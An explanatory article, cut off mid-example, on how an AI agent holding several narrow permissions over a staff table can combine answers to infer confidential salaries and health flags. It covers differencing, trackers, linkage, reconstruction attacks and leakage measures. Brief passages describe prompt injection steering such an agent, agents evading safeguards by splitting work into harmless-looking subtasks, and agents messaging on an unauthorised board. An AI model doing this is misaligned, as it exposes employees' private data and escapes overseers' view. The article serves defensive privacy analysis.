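# How much an AI agent learns from many narrow permissions over one sensitive dataset

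## The agent, the dataset and the permissions

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what with which data. The standard advice for confidential records is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. An organisation that follows this advice with an AI agent may grant it many narrow permissions over one dataset, none of which exposes anything sensitive on its own. But the agent receives all the answers and can combine them. Database researchers encountered this problem long before language models existed, and it arises again with agents because people build them to combine information from many places.

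### What a tool-using agent is

A large language model produces text in response to text and cannot, by itself, open a database. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes this loop. The model works out what the goal requires, picks an action, reads the result and repeats these steps until it has finished the task. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues) lists an agent's core parts as the model, a system prompt (standing instructions that define the agent's function), a memory of past interactions and data, and a set of tools.

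A tool is a function in other software, such as a database query or a mail service. The surrounding program shows the model a description of each tool, and the model writes a structured request, for instance for the payroll total of the legal department. The program, not the model, executes the request and adds the answer to the text that the model reads next. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this step the tool invocation in their review of 89 sources, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that authorisation belongs there, because the model only proposes an action and something outside the model has to decide whether to allow it.

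An agent composes its own queries while it works, whereas ordinary software sends queries that a programmer wrote. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a more autonomous agent does more of its data work out of its user's sight, choosing which sources to join, retrieving more than it returns, and building up results over steps that nobody inspects. Whoever approves its permissions therefore cannot tell in advance which answers it will combine.

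### How an agent gets its permissions, and keeps them

Organisations give agents access in several ways, often at once. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, and several programs may share it. An API key is a secret string that opens a service to anyone who presents it, so a thief with the key gets the same access as the intended agent. OAuth is a standard through which a person lets one online service act for them at another, within named limits called scopes. For example, once an employee clicks "allow", the agent can read files. A scope such as "files.read" names an operation but, as Surapani and colleagues note, does not specify the purpose of the task, the relevant documents, a maximum number of requests or an expiry when the task ends.

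An operator can also connect an agent to a whole tool server, commonly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to language models. The agent can then call the functions the server lists. If someone adds functions later, the agent can call those too, even though nobody has changed its code. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift and recommend a new approval each time it happens.

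An agent can also have the same permissions as the person who set it up. An agent that a sales manager builds inside a customer database can reach whatever the manager can reach, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), which draws on data that the vendor Nudge Security collected from its customers.

A single company can use several of these arrangements at once. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. It found that 52% of organisations ran agents under workload identities (credentials for a piece of running software), 43% under shared service accounts and 31% under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports from the same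 survey that only 36% gave an agent its own identity.

Permissions start out broad partly because the methods phones use don't suit agents. A phone app can ask for access at installation because its needs are already known, but an agent's needs emerge while it works. A phone can also prompt the user each time an app needs access, but an agent may need several pieces of data for one request, and constant prompts would defeat the point of automation. Wu and colleagues add that an agent can use only the tools and data it has been shown, so designers tend to show it everything.

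Several 2026 surveys cover what happens afterwards. Most were commissioned or produced by vendors of security and access-management products, which benefit from alarming results. Aembit, one such vendor, funded the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write its questionnaire; 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. 1Password, which sells credential management, polled 1,000 employees of American firms. Atwell (2026) reports in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* that 40% of the developers among them grant agents access that outlasts the task. Of all respondents, 71% said agents can reach sensitive data such as customer information and HR data.

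Some of this is deliberate. Delinea, another vendor, commissioned a poll of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries about standing access, which stays on whether or not a task is running. In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), 73% agreed that standing access for agents and other software accounts increases risk, and 74% called it necessary for keeping systems running. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports another Delinea study, in which 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ends.

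Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* describes Arrakis Security's twelve-week examination of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still held credentials and connections. Some agents run only once a quarter, so that number overstates neglect, but 44% had not run for 180 days, which is too long for a quarterly schedule. These records of real agents deserve more weight than opinions, although a security vendor's customers are not a random sample. Nudge Security's data also show that OAuth grants last until someone revokes them, and that an agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes roles.

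*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey that asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers to name their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining an agent's permissions, making it the least common answer. Raghu Nandakumara of the vendor Illumio attributed this to friction. He said organisations mean to lock things down once they understand the agent, but rarely reach that point.

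These figures suggest that access tends to remain after the reason for it has ended, so an agent can start a new task still holding permissions from several finished ones. None of the figures measures how many permissions one agent holds over one dataset.

### One staff table, five permissions

An invented company makes the problem concrete. It employs 240 people in nine departments and keeps a staff table with one row for each of them. Three of the rows look like this:

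| Name | Department | Age | Salary | Sick days | Health flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Keller | Legal | 61 | 84,000 | 12 | yes |
| Tom Brandt | Legal | 44 | 71,000 | 2 | no |
| Inés Duarte | Sales | 29 | 46,000 | 0 | no |

The health flag marks a long-term condition that the employee has disclosed to the company. The company treats any named person's salary and health flag as confidential, both inside and outside the firm. Over one year, its office-administration agent receives five permissions, each requested by a different team.

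| Permission | What the agent may request | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Department payroll | The total salary of any department | Finance, January, for the budget |
| Age-band payroll | The total salary of everyone in a ten-year age band | Pensions, March, for a cost forecast |
| Headcounts | The number of staff in any department, age band or combination of the two | Facilities, April, for office planning |
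| Health table | Every row, with a staff code in place of the name, plus department, age band, sick days and health flag | HR, June, for absence statistics |
| Staff-code lookup | The name that belongs to a staff code | Mailroom, November, for parcels |

The database computes each answer from the table's contents on the day of the request, and the agent may ask again at any time.

A reviewer finds little to object to in any one of these permissions. Even the smallest department, Legal, has six members, so its payroll total does not show any one person's pay. Each age band contains more people than that. The headcounts include no pay or health data. The health table is pseudonymised, with codes in place of names. The lookup service returns the name for a code, but the company already prints both on the same badge.

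A *permission* is an agent's right to get answers to a defined set of requests about the dataset. Its *view* is the function of the dataset that it lets the agent see. If x is the staff table and f₁ to f₅ are the five views, department payroll is f₁, which takes the 240 rows of x and returns nine totals. A *secret* is a fact about the dataset that the owner wants to protect, such as Keller's salary or her health flag.

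The *holder* is everyone whose knowledge has to be counted together: an agent, its copies, its sub-agents (further agents to which it hands parts of a task) and whoever reads their output. Counting only one running program would miss what an agent can write to memory in one session and recall in another, for a different user. Lahjouji and Colaco also describe information that is harmless in isolation but reveals something sensitive once several agents pool what they hold, which can happen without any transfer of permissions. In one pattern in the Arrakis data, an agent passes a task to a second agent and gets back output that the second agent obtained under its own permissions. Operators do not always know which agents are in contact. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages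 and files on an unauthorised message board, as Help Net Security also recounts.

*Leakage* is how much the answers reduce a holder's uncertainty about the dataset or about a secret. *Cumulative leakage* is the leakage from all the answers a holder has received under all its permissions, taken together. For the office agent, this means studying the combined view (f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x), f₄(x), f₅(x)) along with every older answer the holder has kept, because older answers describe earlier versions of the table, as January's payroll total does.

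### Requesting, inferring and passing on

The statement "The agent has no access to salaries" can be true of this company and still leave out most of the risk. It describes only what the agent is allowed to request. Access control sets those limits before any data moves, and here it lets the agent request Legal's payroll but not Keller's salary.

The agent could also *infer* a fact that appears in no answer, even if every request is legitimate. Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish two cases. In the first, a single response may let someone deduce an attribute that it does not contain. In the second, which they call compositional leakage, the disclosure emerges only when someone combines two or more responses, each of them within policy.

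The agent can also *pass on* information. If it has worked out Keller's salary, it can put the figure in a report, a request to another tool or a memory that other people's sessions read. Information-flow control deals with this by labelling data, keeping the labels attached as the data move, and blocking forbidden destinations. An agent can pass on information without inferring anything, for example by pasting the health table into an email, and it can infer a salary without mentioning it to anyone.

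### Three ways it goes wrong

The first case involves no attacker. A finance manager asks the agent why Legal's payroll rose between two months. If one person joined the department in that time and nothing else changed, the difference between the two totals is that person's salary, and a helpful explanation will include it. Wu and colleagues base their threat model partly on agents like this, whose models make mistakes but are not malicious. For example, a vaguely worded tool description can lead such an agent to collect and share data that the task does not require.

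In the second case, an outsider steers the agent through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions in a web page, email or document that it should treat only as data. The outsider has no permissions over the staff table but now directs an agent that has five. In the 1Password survey, 47% of developers agreed that one of their agents had taken an unintended action after following such instructions. They were agreeing with a statement that already named the cause, so the figure is better evidence that developers recognise the problem than of how often it occurs.

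The third case is a colleague, such as a team leader who is not allowed to see health records but can still ask the agent a few ordinary questions each week. If the agent uses a shared service account, the database checks the account's rights, not the team leader's. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A later investigation may not get far either, because when an agent runs on an employee's credentials, the logs attribute its actions to the employee. Help Net Security reports Nudge Security's complaint that this makes it hard to tell the person's actions from the agent's.

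The five permissions and the table are the same in all three cases, so the most that anyone could learn from the answers is also the same. The cases differ in who ends up with the answers and how hard they search. The finance manager may come across one salary by chance, while the outsider can have the agent work through the whole table.

### Why least privilege does not limit the total

Least privilege means granting a permission only if the task needs it. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, what arguments the agent may send, how much of the output goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Each of these checks covers only one grant or one call. The invented company could apply them all correctly and still approve all five permissions, because each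 permission is narrow and serves a real task.

The staff-code lookup leaks nothing about anyone's health, because names and codes have nothing to do with illness. If 30 of the 240 rows in the health table carry the flag, someone who reads that table and knows only Keller's name can only give her the average one-in-eight chance of having a condition. An agent with both permissions can look up all 240 codes and put a name to every flag, so it knows for certain whether Keller is flagged. Adding up the separate leakages would therefore give a figure far below the true total, and stricter reviews of single permissions would not correct the error.

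Surapani and colleagues reach the same conclusion about tools in general, and they list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. They also warn that standard database remedies, such as auditing queries and adding noise, do not carry over directly to agents that combine very different sources through natural-language reasoning. Their example is a personal assistant with access to calendar, location, email and contacts. The staff table is easier to handle because all five views are functions of one dataset, and its owner can write them down.

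When permissions are approved separately, no one writes them all down in one place. The mailroom's request in November concerns names on parcels. To see a problem with it, the reviewer would have to know that HR obtained the health table in June, that the same agent still holds that permission, and that the two views share a column.

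## How permitted answers combine into protected facts

The health table and the staff-code lookup together expose every health flag because they share a column. Other combinations are harder to spot because they involve only totals and counts, which don't list individuals. Privacy researchers often call this the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that reveal little separately reveal much more when combined. Combining them can be as simple as one subtraction or can require solving a system of several billion equations.

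### Subtracting one total from another

Differencing means requesting totals for two groups that differ by one member, then subtracting. Suppose Pensions, to plan for retirements, gets the agent one more permission, which lets it request the total pay of any department's members under 60. The Research department has 8 people and a payroll of 512,000. Its 7 members under 60 earn a total of 441,000, so the eighth earns 71,000. Both groups are larger than the Legal department, so a reviewer who accepted Legal's payroll total would have no reason to stop either request.

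The subtraction gives a salary without a name, but the agent can find the name through its other permissions. The headcounts confirm that Research has exactly one member aged 60 or over, and the health table and the lookup together identify that person.

An agent that keeps the previous day's answers can do differencing over time without the extra permission, because the totals change whenever the table does. Inés Duarte in Sales is 29 and earns 46,000. On her thirtieth birthday, her salary moves from the total for staff in their twenties to the total for staff in their thirties. If nothing else has changed, the twenties total is 46,000 lower than it was the day before. The health table lists age bands, so exactly one row now has a different band, and the lookup again gives the name. If the company's 240 employees are spread evenly by age, about 24 of them cross a ten-year boundary each year.

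### Why a minimum group size does not stop it

A rule that refuses any total covering fewer than five people would still allow the Research totals. Raising the minimum doesn't help much if the agent can choose its groups freely, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979).

They studied databases that give exact answers about a group only if it has between k and n − k members, where n is the number of records. Without the upper limit, someone could find Keller's salary by subtracting the total for everyone except Keller from the total for everyone. A tracker is a description of a group that lets someone calculate a forbidden answer from permitted ones.

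The simplest kind uses what the questioner already knows about one person. In the paper's example table of 12 university employees, Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. The database does not return a total for her alone, but it does return the total salary of all the women, $90,000, and of all the women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. Dodd therefore earns the difference, $15,000.

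A general tracker works for everyone in the table and requires no prior knowledge of anybody. Any group with between 2k and n − 2k members can serve as one. Suppose the company replaces its payroll permissions with a single permission that returns the total salary of any group the agent can describe by department and age. The company allows only groups of 20 to 220 people, which rules out even Legal's total. Keller is the only member of Legal aged 60 or over, and the agent uses the 110 employees under 40 as its tracker.

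| Group requested | Members | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 110 | 5,300,000 |
| 40 or over | 130 | 7,900,000 |
| Under 40, or in Legal and 60 or over | 111 | 5,384,000 |
| 40 or over, or in Legal and 60 or over | 130 | 7,900,000 |

The top two rows add up to the company's whole payroll, 13,200,000. The bottom two add up to 13,284,000, because together they count every employee once and Keller twice. The difference, 84,000, is her salary. If q(C) is the total for the forbidden group C and T is the tracker, the calculation is:

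q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

This works for any minimum up to a quarter of the records, or 60 people in this company. A related method that uses two groups, one inside the other, extends the limit to a third. A company that refused every total covering fewer than 80 of its 240 staff would get few useful statistics from its own table. A questioner who has a tracker needs at most six queries, and trackers are easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite a result by Jan Schlörer that, if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so a questioner could usually find one by guessing.

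### Totals as equations

Differencing and trackers both work by solving simultaneous equations. The 240 salaries are the unknowns, and each payroll total is an equation that adds up one group's salaries. Differencing subtracts one equation from another, and the tracker adds two and subtracts two. In general, a set of totals determines Keller's salary if and only if someone can multiply the equations by suitable numbers and add them so that only Keller's salary remains. Two equations can be enough for this, although determining all 240 salaries takes 240 independent equations.

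By this test, the original five permissions protect salaries fairly well on any single day. If all employees are between 20 and 69, the agent can get nine department totals and five age-band totals. Both sets add up to the same company payroll, so they give 13 independent equations in 240 unknowns. These equations reveal one person's salary only if the groups overlap in an unusual way, such as an age band made up of one whole department plus one outsider. Fixing the groups in advance therefore protects salaries better than a size limit on groups that the agent can choose.

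The protection weakens because each birthday, hire or departure adds equations but leaves most of the unknowns unchanged. The company's access rules don't track how many equations have accumulated. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton similarly complained in *Secure Databases* (1979) that the newer access controls of their day could track where information had come from but did not record what the database had already released.

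An agent can work out some secrets from fewer equations because they can take only a few values. A health flag is either 0 or 1, so if the count of flagged staff in a group of six is 0, that one equation reveals all six flags.

### Joining tables without names

Linkage combines individual rows instead of totals. Suppose the company removes the staff code from the health table and cancels the lookup. It then gives the agent a second table for a fair-pay study, with one row per employee showing department, age band and salary. Neither table contains a name or code. But Keller is the only member of Legal in her sixties, so that combination appears once in each table, and the two rows must describe the same person. Joined, they show that a member of Legal in their sixties earns 84,000 and has a long-term condition, and anyone who works near Keller can identify her from that.

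Attributes such as department and age are called quasi-identifiers, because each applies to many people but a combination of them may apply to only one. To attach names, an intruder needs a source that lists names with these attributes. *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information* gives a voter list as an example, and describes how an intruder without one can build a similar list by linking two other sources. In an office, a birthday calendar would be enough. An agent with the headcount permission can also find out which combinations of department and age band have only one member.

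Records are much easier to match when they share more attributes. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* used a machine-learning program to match people's physical activity records from different days of the week in an American health survey. With the activity data and a set of demographic attributes, the program re-identified between 92.8% and 94.9% of adults, depending on the days. When the only demographic attributes were age and gender, it re-identified 32.0%. Both sets of records came from the same survey, which makes matching easier than it would be against an unrelated source.

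### Rebuilding a table from inexact answers

So far the answers have been exact. A company might instead round its counts or add a small random error to each, which makes any single subtraction unreliable. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors do not protect the table if the questioner can ask enough questions.

In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as a health flag. The questioner chooses random groups, with each person having an even chance of being in each one. For each group, the database returns the number of flagged people, with an error of at most E. If E is much smaller than the square root of n, roughly n(log n)² queries are enough, with high probability, to recover all but a tiny fraction of the bits. The calculation is practical because its running time grows only as a power of n. For 240 employees, the square root is about 15, but the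 theorem concerns large n, so this is only a rough guide to how much error this company would need.

A simpler case helps explain the proof. Suppose the agent could ask how many people are flagged in every possible group, and every answer was within 5 of the true count. The agent then looks for any list of 240 flags whose counts are also within 5 of every answer. The people this list wrongly marks as unflagged form a group. The true count for that group is its full size, and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within 5 of the same answer, so the group has at most 10 members. The same argument applies to people wrongly marked as flagged, so any list the agent finds is wrong about at most 20 of the 240 employees.

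Asking about every group would take 2²⁴⁰ requests, which is impossible. Dinur and Nissim showed that asking about far fewer groups, chosen at random, works nearly as well. Suppose a list is wrong about a tenth of the staff. In a random group, its false positives and false negatives partly cancel out, but rarely completely, so the count it predicts typically differs from the true count by an amount that grows with the square root of n. If the database's errors are much smaller than that, they can't account for the difference, so the answer rules out the list.

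Each random query has a reasonable chance of eliminating any particular bad list. There are at most 2ⁿ lists, so after enough queries the chance that any bad list remains is very small. To find a good list without checking them all, the questioner lets each flag take any value between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a standard method for satisfying many linear constraints) to fit the answers, and rounds the results.

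The general lesson is that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* cites a textbook by Dwork and Roth that calls this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. The discovery also led directly to differential privacy, which adds noise to answers and calibrates it to a fixed privacy budget.

The theorem assumes that the questioner knows exactly who is in each group. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, discusses later versions of the attack that work on more natural statistics, such as cross-tabulations. These versions assume that the attacker has everyone's full record except for one sensitive attribute, which the review calls an important limitation in practice. The office agent nearly meets the assumption for salaries, because the health table and the lookup give it every employee's name, department and age band. It can't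 freely choose its groups under the original five permissions, but an agent that writes its own database queries may be able to.

### The 2010 census

Statistical agencies long treated tables of totals as safer than individual records. The US Census Bureau followed this practice in 2010, publishing more than 150 billion statistics while keeping the individual records confidential. Most of the statistics were for individual census blocks, which can have a single resident. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that included Bureau staff, tested whether the published tables revealed the confidential records.

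One block in Yankton, South Dakota, shows how the attack works. A table of race shows one resident, who is white. A table of sex by age shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a table of ethnicity shows that he is not Hispanic. Together, the three tables give his full record, which none of them contains alone. For larger blocks, the team wrote each published count as an equation in the unknown records and used a solver to find whole-number solutions. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which supplied about 5 billion independent statistics for populated areas. Each rebuilt record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

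A reconstruction that fits the tables may still be wrong. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that there are a practically infinite number of possible reconstructions, each assigning different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records on which any two valid reconstructions could differ. When age is divided into 38 groups, that share is zero in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, so only one set of records fits each of those blocks. Anyone can confirm this using only public data. Across the country, no alternative reconstruction could differ on more than 20.1% of records.

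The team also repeated the calculation with 32 sets of tables instead of 34, and the number of people in fully determined blocks fell from 97 million to 83 million. The two omitted sets only counted people by race, one for all ages and the other for adults, yet including them completed the reconstruction for 14 million more people.

To put names to the records, the team linked them by block, sex and age to commercial databases with names and addresses. They then checked the inferred race and ethnicity against the confidential census responses. The main dispute is about this part of the work.

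*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) examined how many of the matches in an earlier version of the attack could be expected by chance. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched somebody in the same block on age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex, and found that a randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone in a block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right in 77.8% of cases. Multiplying the two gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure, and they concluded that the reconstruction performs little better than chance.

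Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing does about as well as their attack on average. With the commercial databases, the attack was right about race and ethnicity for 41.2% of the people it linked, while guessing the most common answer in each block was right for 45.9%. But they reject the average as a measure of harm, because guessing the most common answer is always wrong about people who differ from their neighbours, and these are the people whom the tables expose. The team found 3.4 million such people who were also unique in their block by sex and age and lived in a fully determined block. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

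The staff table shows why this answer is convincing. If 30 of the 240 employees have a health flag, guessing "no flag" for everybody is right 87.5% of the time but identifies none of the 30. The accuracy of such guesses does not protect Keller if the agent can find her flag. Abowd and colleagues therefore compare what an attacker can infer about a person with what the attacker could have inferred if that person's record had been left out. They do not count a guess as a breach if it could have been made just as well without the record. For example, 96.7% of residents in Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as white alone, so anyone can make a good guess about a resident's race, whether or not that resident answered the census.

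The critics have a stronger case when they argue that a real attack is unlikely. An attacker would need accurate names, addresses, sexes and ages from another source, and only 37.1% of the commercial records matched a census record on person, block, sex and age group. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's responses. Ruggles and Van Riper also consider attributes such as age and race not very sensitive. But they acknowledge that one published table can easily be rearranged into individual records that are near-perfect apart from exact ages. The two sides therefore disagree more about what an intruder would gain than about whether published totals can reveal individual records.

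### What an agent changes

Many of these methods are decades old, but they used to require patience and some skill. In Schlörer's medical database, ten characteristics were enough to single out almost any patient, and someone who knew a patient's ten might need up to 1,024 queries to find a tracker for that patient. A clerk would probably give up, but an agent can run the queries in a loop. It can also adapt its queries, for example by enlarging a group the database refused as too small and subtracting the extra members later. If it can run code, it can pass all the answers to an equation solver.

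Such agents also normally work by breaking a question into smaller ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Agents Under Attack* that an earlier security instruction may also lose its influence during long tasks of this kind, as intermediate results pile up in the text the model reads.

Agents also bring in outside knowledge. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports a 2026 study by Li in which agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to specific people. The agents got past the safeguards by splitting the work into subtasks that each looked harmless.

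A fact from outside the dataset gives the agent another equation. Suppose Legal's payroll is 411,000 for six people. An old job advertisement gives the salary for Tom Brandt's post as 71,000, and a published pay scale lists 64,000 for each of the four junior members. That leaves 84,000 for Keller. The agent made only one permitted request to the staff table, for the six-person total, and did not need differencing or a tracker.

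The person asking can also supply some of the missing facts. Brandt knows his own salary and perhaps those of a few colleagues, and he counts as part of the holder if he reads the agent's output. The company can list every equation its own views provide, but not those from the web or its staff. An analysis of the five permissions alone therefore gives a minimum for what a holder could work out.

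## Measuring what a set of permissions reveals

To compare two sets of permissions, a company needs to measure their cumulative leakage, or at least rank them by it. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver can learn from a message, provides ways to do both. Its measures depend only on what an agent could infer from the answers, whether or not it does so, and therefore describe the most that a holder of the permissions could learn.

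### Views as partitions

A company with two employees, Keller and Brandt, is small enough to work through completely. The holder knows that exactly one of them has a health flag, but not which one. The company has assigned them the staff codes A and B at random. The health table has only two columns, code and flag, and the lookup gives the name for a code. That leaves four possible datasets:

| Dataset | Keller's code | Flagged employee | Code on the flagged row |
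|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Keller | A |
| 2 | A | Brandt | B |
| 3 | B | Keller | B |
| 4 | B | Brandt | A |

If the health table shows the flag on row A, the holder knows only that the dataset is 1 or 4. If the flag is on row B, it is 2 or 3. The view therefore splits the possibilities into the cells {1, 4} and {2, 3}. The lookup splits them into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A division into cells that don't overlap is called a partition. Every exact view defines a partition in which two datasets share a cell if the view returns the same answer for both.

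A holder with both answers knows which cell of each partition contains the dataset. Intersecting the cells of the two partitions gives their common refinement, the coarsest partition that keeps every boundary of both. Here it has four cells with one dataset in each, so the holder knows exactly which dataset it is. In *A Lattice of Information*, Landauer and Redmond (1993) used partitions to compare what programs reveal. A lattice is an ordered structure in which any two elements have a least element above both. *A Quantale of Information* (2021) explains that in the lattice of information, the least element above two others represents the effect of combining their information.

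A secret is also a partition. For example, whether Keller has the flag separates datasets {1, 3} from {2, 4}. A set of views always reveals a secret if each cell of their common refinement lies inside a single cell of the secret. The health table alone does not meet this condition, because each of its cells contains one dataset in which Keller has the flag and one in which Brandt has it. The lookup alone does not meet it for the same reason, but the two together do.

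Partitions also show when a new permission is redundant. An agent that already receives all nine department totals learns nothing new from the company's total payroll, because the department partition refines the company-wide one. This comparison needs no probabilities. *Algebraic Foundations for Quantitative Information Flow* shows that a finer partition always leaks at least as much as a coarser one, whether the measure is entropy, the chance of guessing the secret in a given number of tries or the expected number of guesses. Most pairs of views can't be ranked this way. For example, neither the health table nor the lookup refines the other, so comparing them requires a numerical measure of leakage.

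### Counting in bits

The entropy of an unknown quantity measures how uncertain someone is about it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Entropy is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes/no questions needed to find the value, and it is measured in bits. Four equally likely datasets have an entropy of 2 bits. Keller's flag in the two-person company has an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss. In the company of 240, where 30 people have a flag, the entropy of hers is only 0.54 bits, because a guess of "no" is usually right.

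Mutual information measures how much an answer Y reduces the uncertainty about X, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term is the average entropy that remains once the holder has seen Y. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(Y) − H(Y | X). For an exact view, the dataset determines the answer, so H(Y | X) is zero and the view leaks H(Y) bits about the dataset. H(Y) measures how unpredictable the answer was. The health table and the lookup each leak 1 bit about the two-person dataset.

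The chain rule breaks the cumulative leakage of several answers into steps:

I(X; Y₁, …, Yₖ) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(X; Yₖ | Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁)

Each term is the information one more answer adds for a holder that already has the earlier answers. Changing the order can change the terms but not the total. The same rule holds with a secret S in place of X, and it explains why no permission adds a fixed amount of information. The lookup adds 0 bits about Keller's flag for an agent without the health table and 1 bit for an agent with it.

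### The total for the dataset and for one person

For the dataset as a whole, adding up the separate leakages of exact views never gives too low a figure. The proof starts from the symmetric form of mutual information:

I(X; Y₁, …, Yₖ) = H(Y₁, …, Yₖ) − H(Y₁, …, Yₖ | X)

The last term is zero because the dataset determines every answer. The remaining joint entropy is at most H(Y₁) + … + H(Yₖ), and each H(Yᵢ) is the separate leakage I(X; Yᵢ). Overlap between the answers makes the total leakage smaller than this sum. For example, any thirteen of the company's fourteen department and age-band totals determine the last one.

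The bound also holds if the database adds fresh, independent noise to every answer. The last term then splits into H(Y₁ | X) + … + H(Yₖ | X), and subtracting each of these from the entropy of its answer again gives the separate leakages. The bound can fail if the answers share their noise. Suppose the database picks one large random number each morning and adds it to every total it returns that day. Each total is nearly useless alone, but the random number cancels out when the agent subtracts one total from another.

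No such bound exists for a single secret. In the two-person company, the health table and the lookup each leak 0 bits about Keller's flag, but together they leak the full 1 bit. The proof fails because S, unlike X, does not determine the answers. Whoever has the flag, the flagged row can be A or B, and so can Keller's code, but the two letters match if Keller has the flag and differ if Brandt does. The flag's owner can therefore be learned only by comparing the two answers. About the whole dataset, the health table and the lookup leak 1 bit each and 2 bits together, which the sum bound allows.

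In the company of 240, the same two permissions leak 0.54 bits about Keller's flag, which is again all the uncertainty there is. The health table alone leaks nothing only if the holder already knows that 30 people are flagged. Otherwise the table shows how common the flag is, which changes the estimate for everybody. The table must also lack its department and age columns, which would identify Keller's row because she is the only member of Legal in her sixties.

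Differencing works the same way. Suppose the six salaries in Legal are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15,000. The agent can request Legal's total and, under the extra permission that Pensions obtained, the total for its members under 60, who are everyone except Keller. The approximate leakages are:

| Answers received | Bits about the six salaries | Bits about Keller's salary |
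|---|---|---|
| Total for all six | 17.2 | 0.13 |
| Total for the five under 60 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Both | 33.0 | 15.9 |

A reviewer who measured how much each permission reveals on its own about Keller's salary and added the results would get 0.13 bits, less than a hundredth of the true figure. Lahjouji and Colaco count this kind of compositional leakage as one of the two risks least protected against in agents that work with data.

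Limits on individual parts can also fail when several agents share a task. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) analysed a chain of N agents, each of which has private information and passes only its output to the next. They prove that if each output reveals at most ε about that agent's own private information, the final output reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε about all of it. For five agents that is 31ε, whereas a simple sum would give 5ε. They report that leakage also rose with the length of the chain in their experiments, but because the result is an upper bound, actual leakage may grow more slowly. The proof also assumes that the agents' private information is independent, whereas columns of one staff table, such as age and salary, are usually related.

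### What a limit on total bits guarantees

The sum bound still says something about every individual secret. Keller's salary is part of the dataset, so the answers cannot reveal more about it than they reveal about the dataset as a whole:

I(S; Y₁, …, Yₖ) ≤ I(X; Y₁, …, Yₖ) ≤ total bits released

An answer that can take m different values carries at most log₂ m bits. The company can therefore calculate a limit from the format of the answers, without estimating probabilities or listing its secrets. The limit also covers an agent that chooses each request after reading the previous answer, because k answers of at most b bits each can form at most 2ᵏᵇ different sequences.

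The weakness of this limit is that it doesn't depend on what the bits describe. A whole number between 0 and 1,048,575 takes 20 bits, so the limit is 20 bits whatever the number represents. It could be a department's payroll, which reveals very little about any one member. It could also be Keller's exact salary, or the health flags of 20 named employees written as ones and zeros.

The problem is worse for the office agent. If the company assigned its 240 staff codes at random, the full lookup releases about 1,557 bits, none of which concerns anyone's health. All 240 health flags together contain only about 127 bits. A cap high enough to allow the lookup would therefore be about twelve times what is needed to release every flag, and lowering it enough to protect the flags would block the lookup the mailroom uses for parcels. Counting total bits works better for secrets that are long and hard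 to guess, such as a cryptographic key, but offers almost no protection for a yes/no fact about one person.

### When an average hides a disclosure

Mutual information is an average, and in 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith showed how badly that average can mislead. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats his example, which compares two programs that handle a secret 64-bit number whose possible values are all equally likely. One program publishes the entire number if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise publishes only a 1. The other always publishes 9 of the 64 bits.

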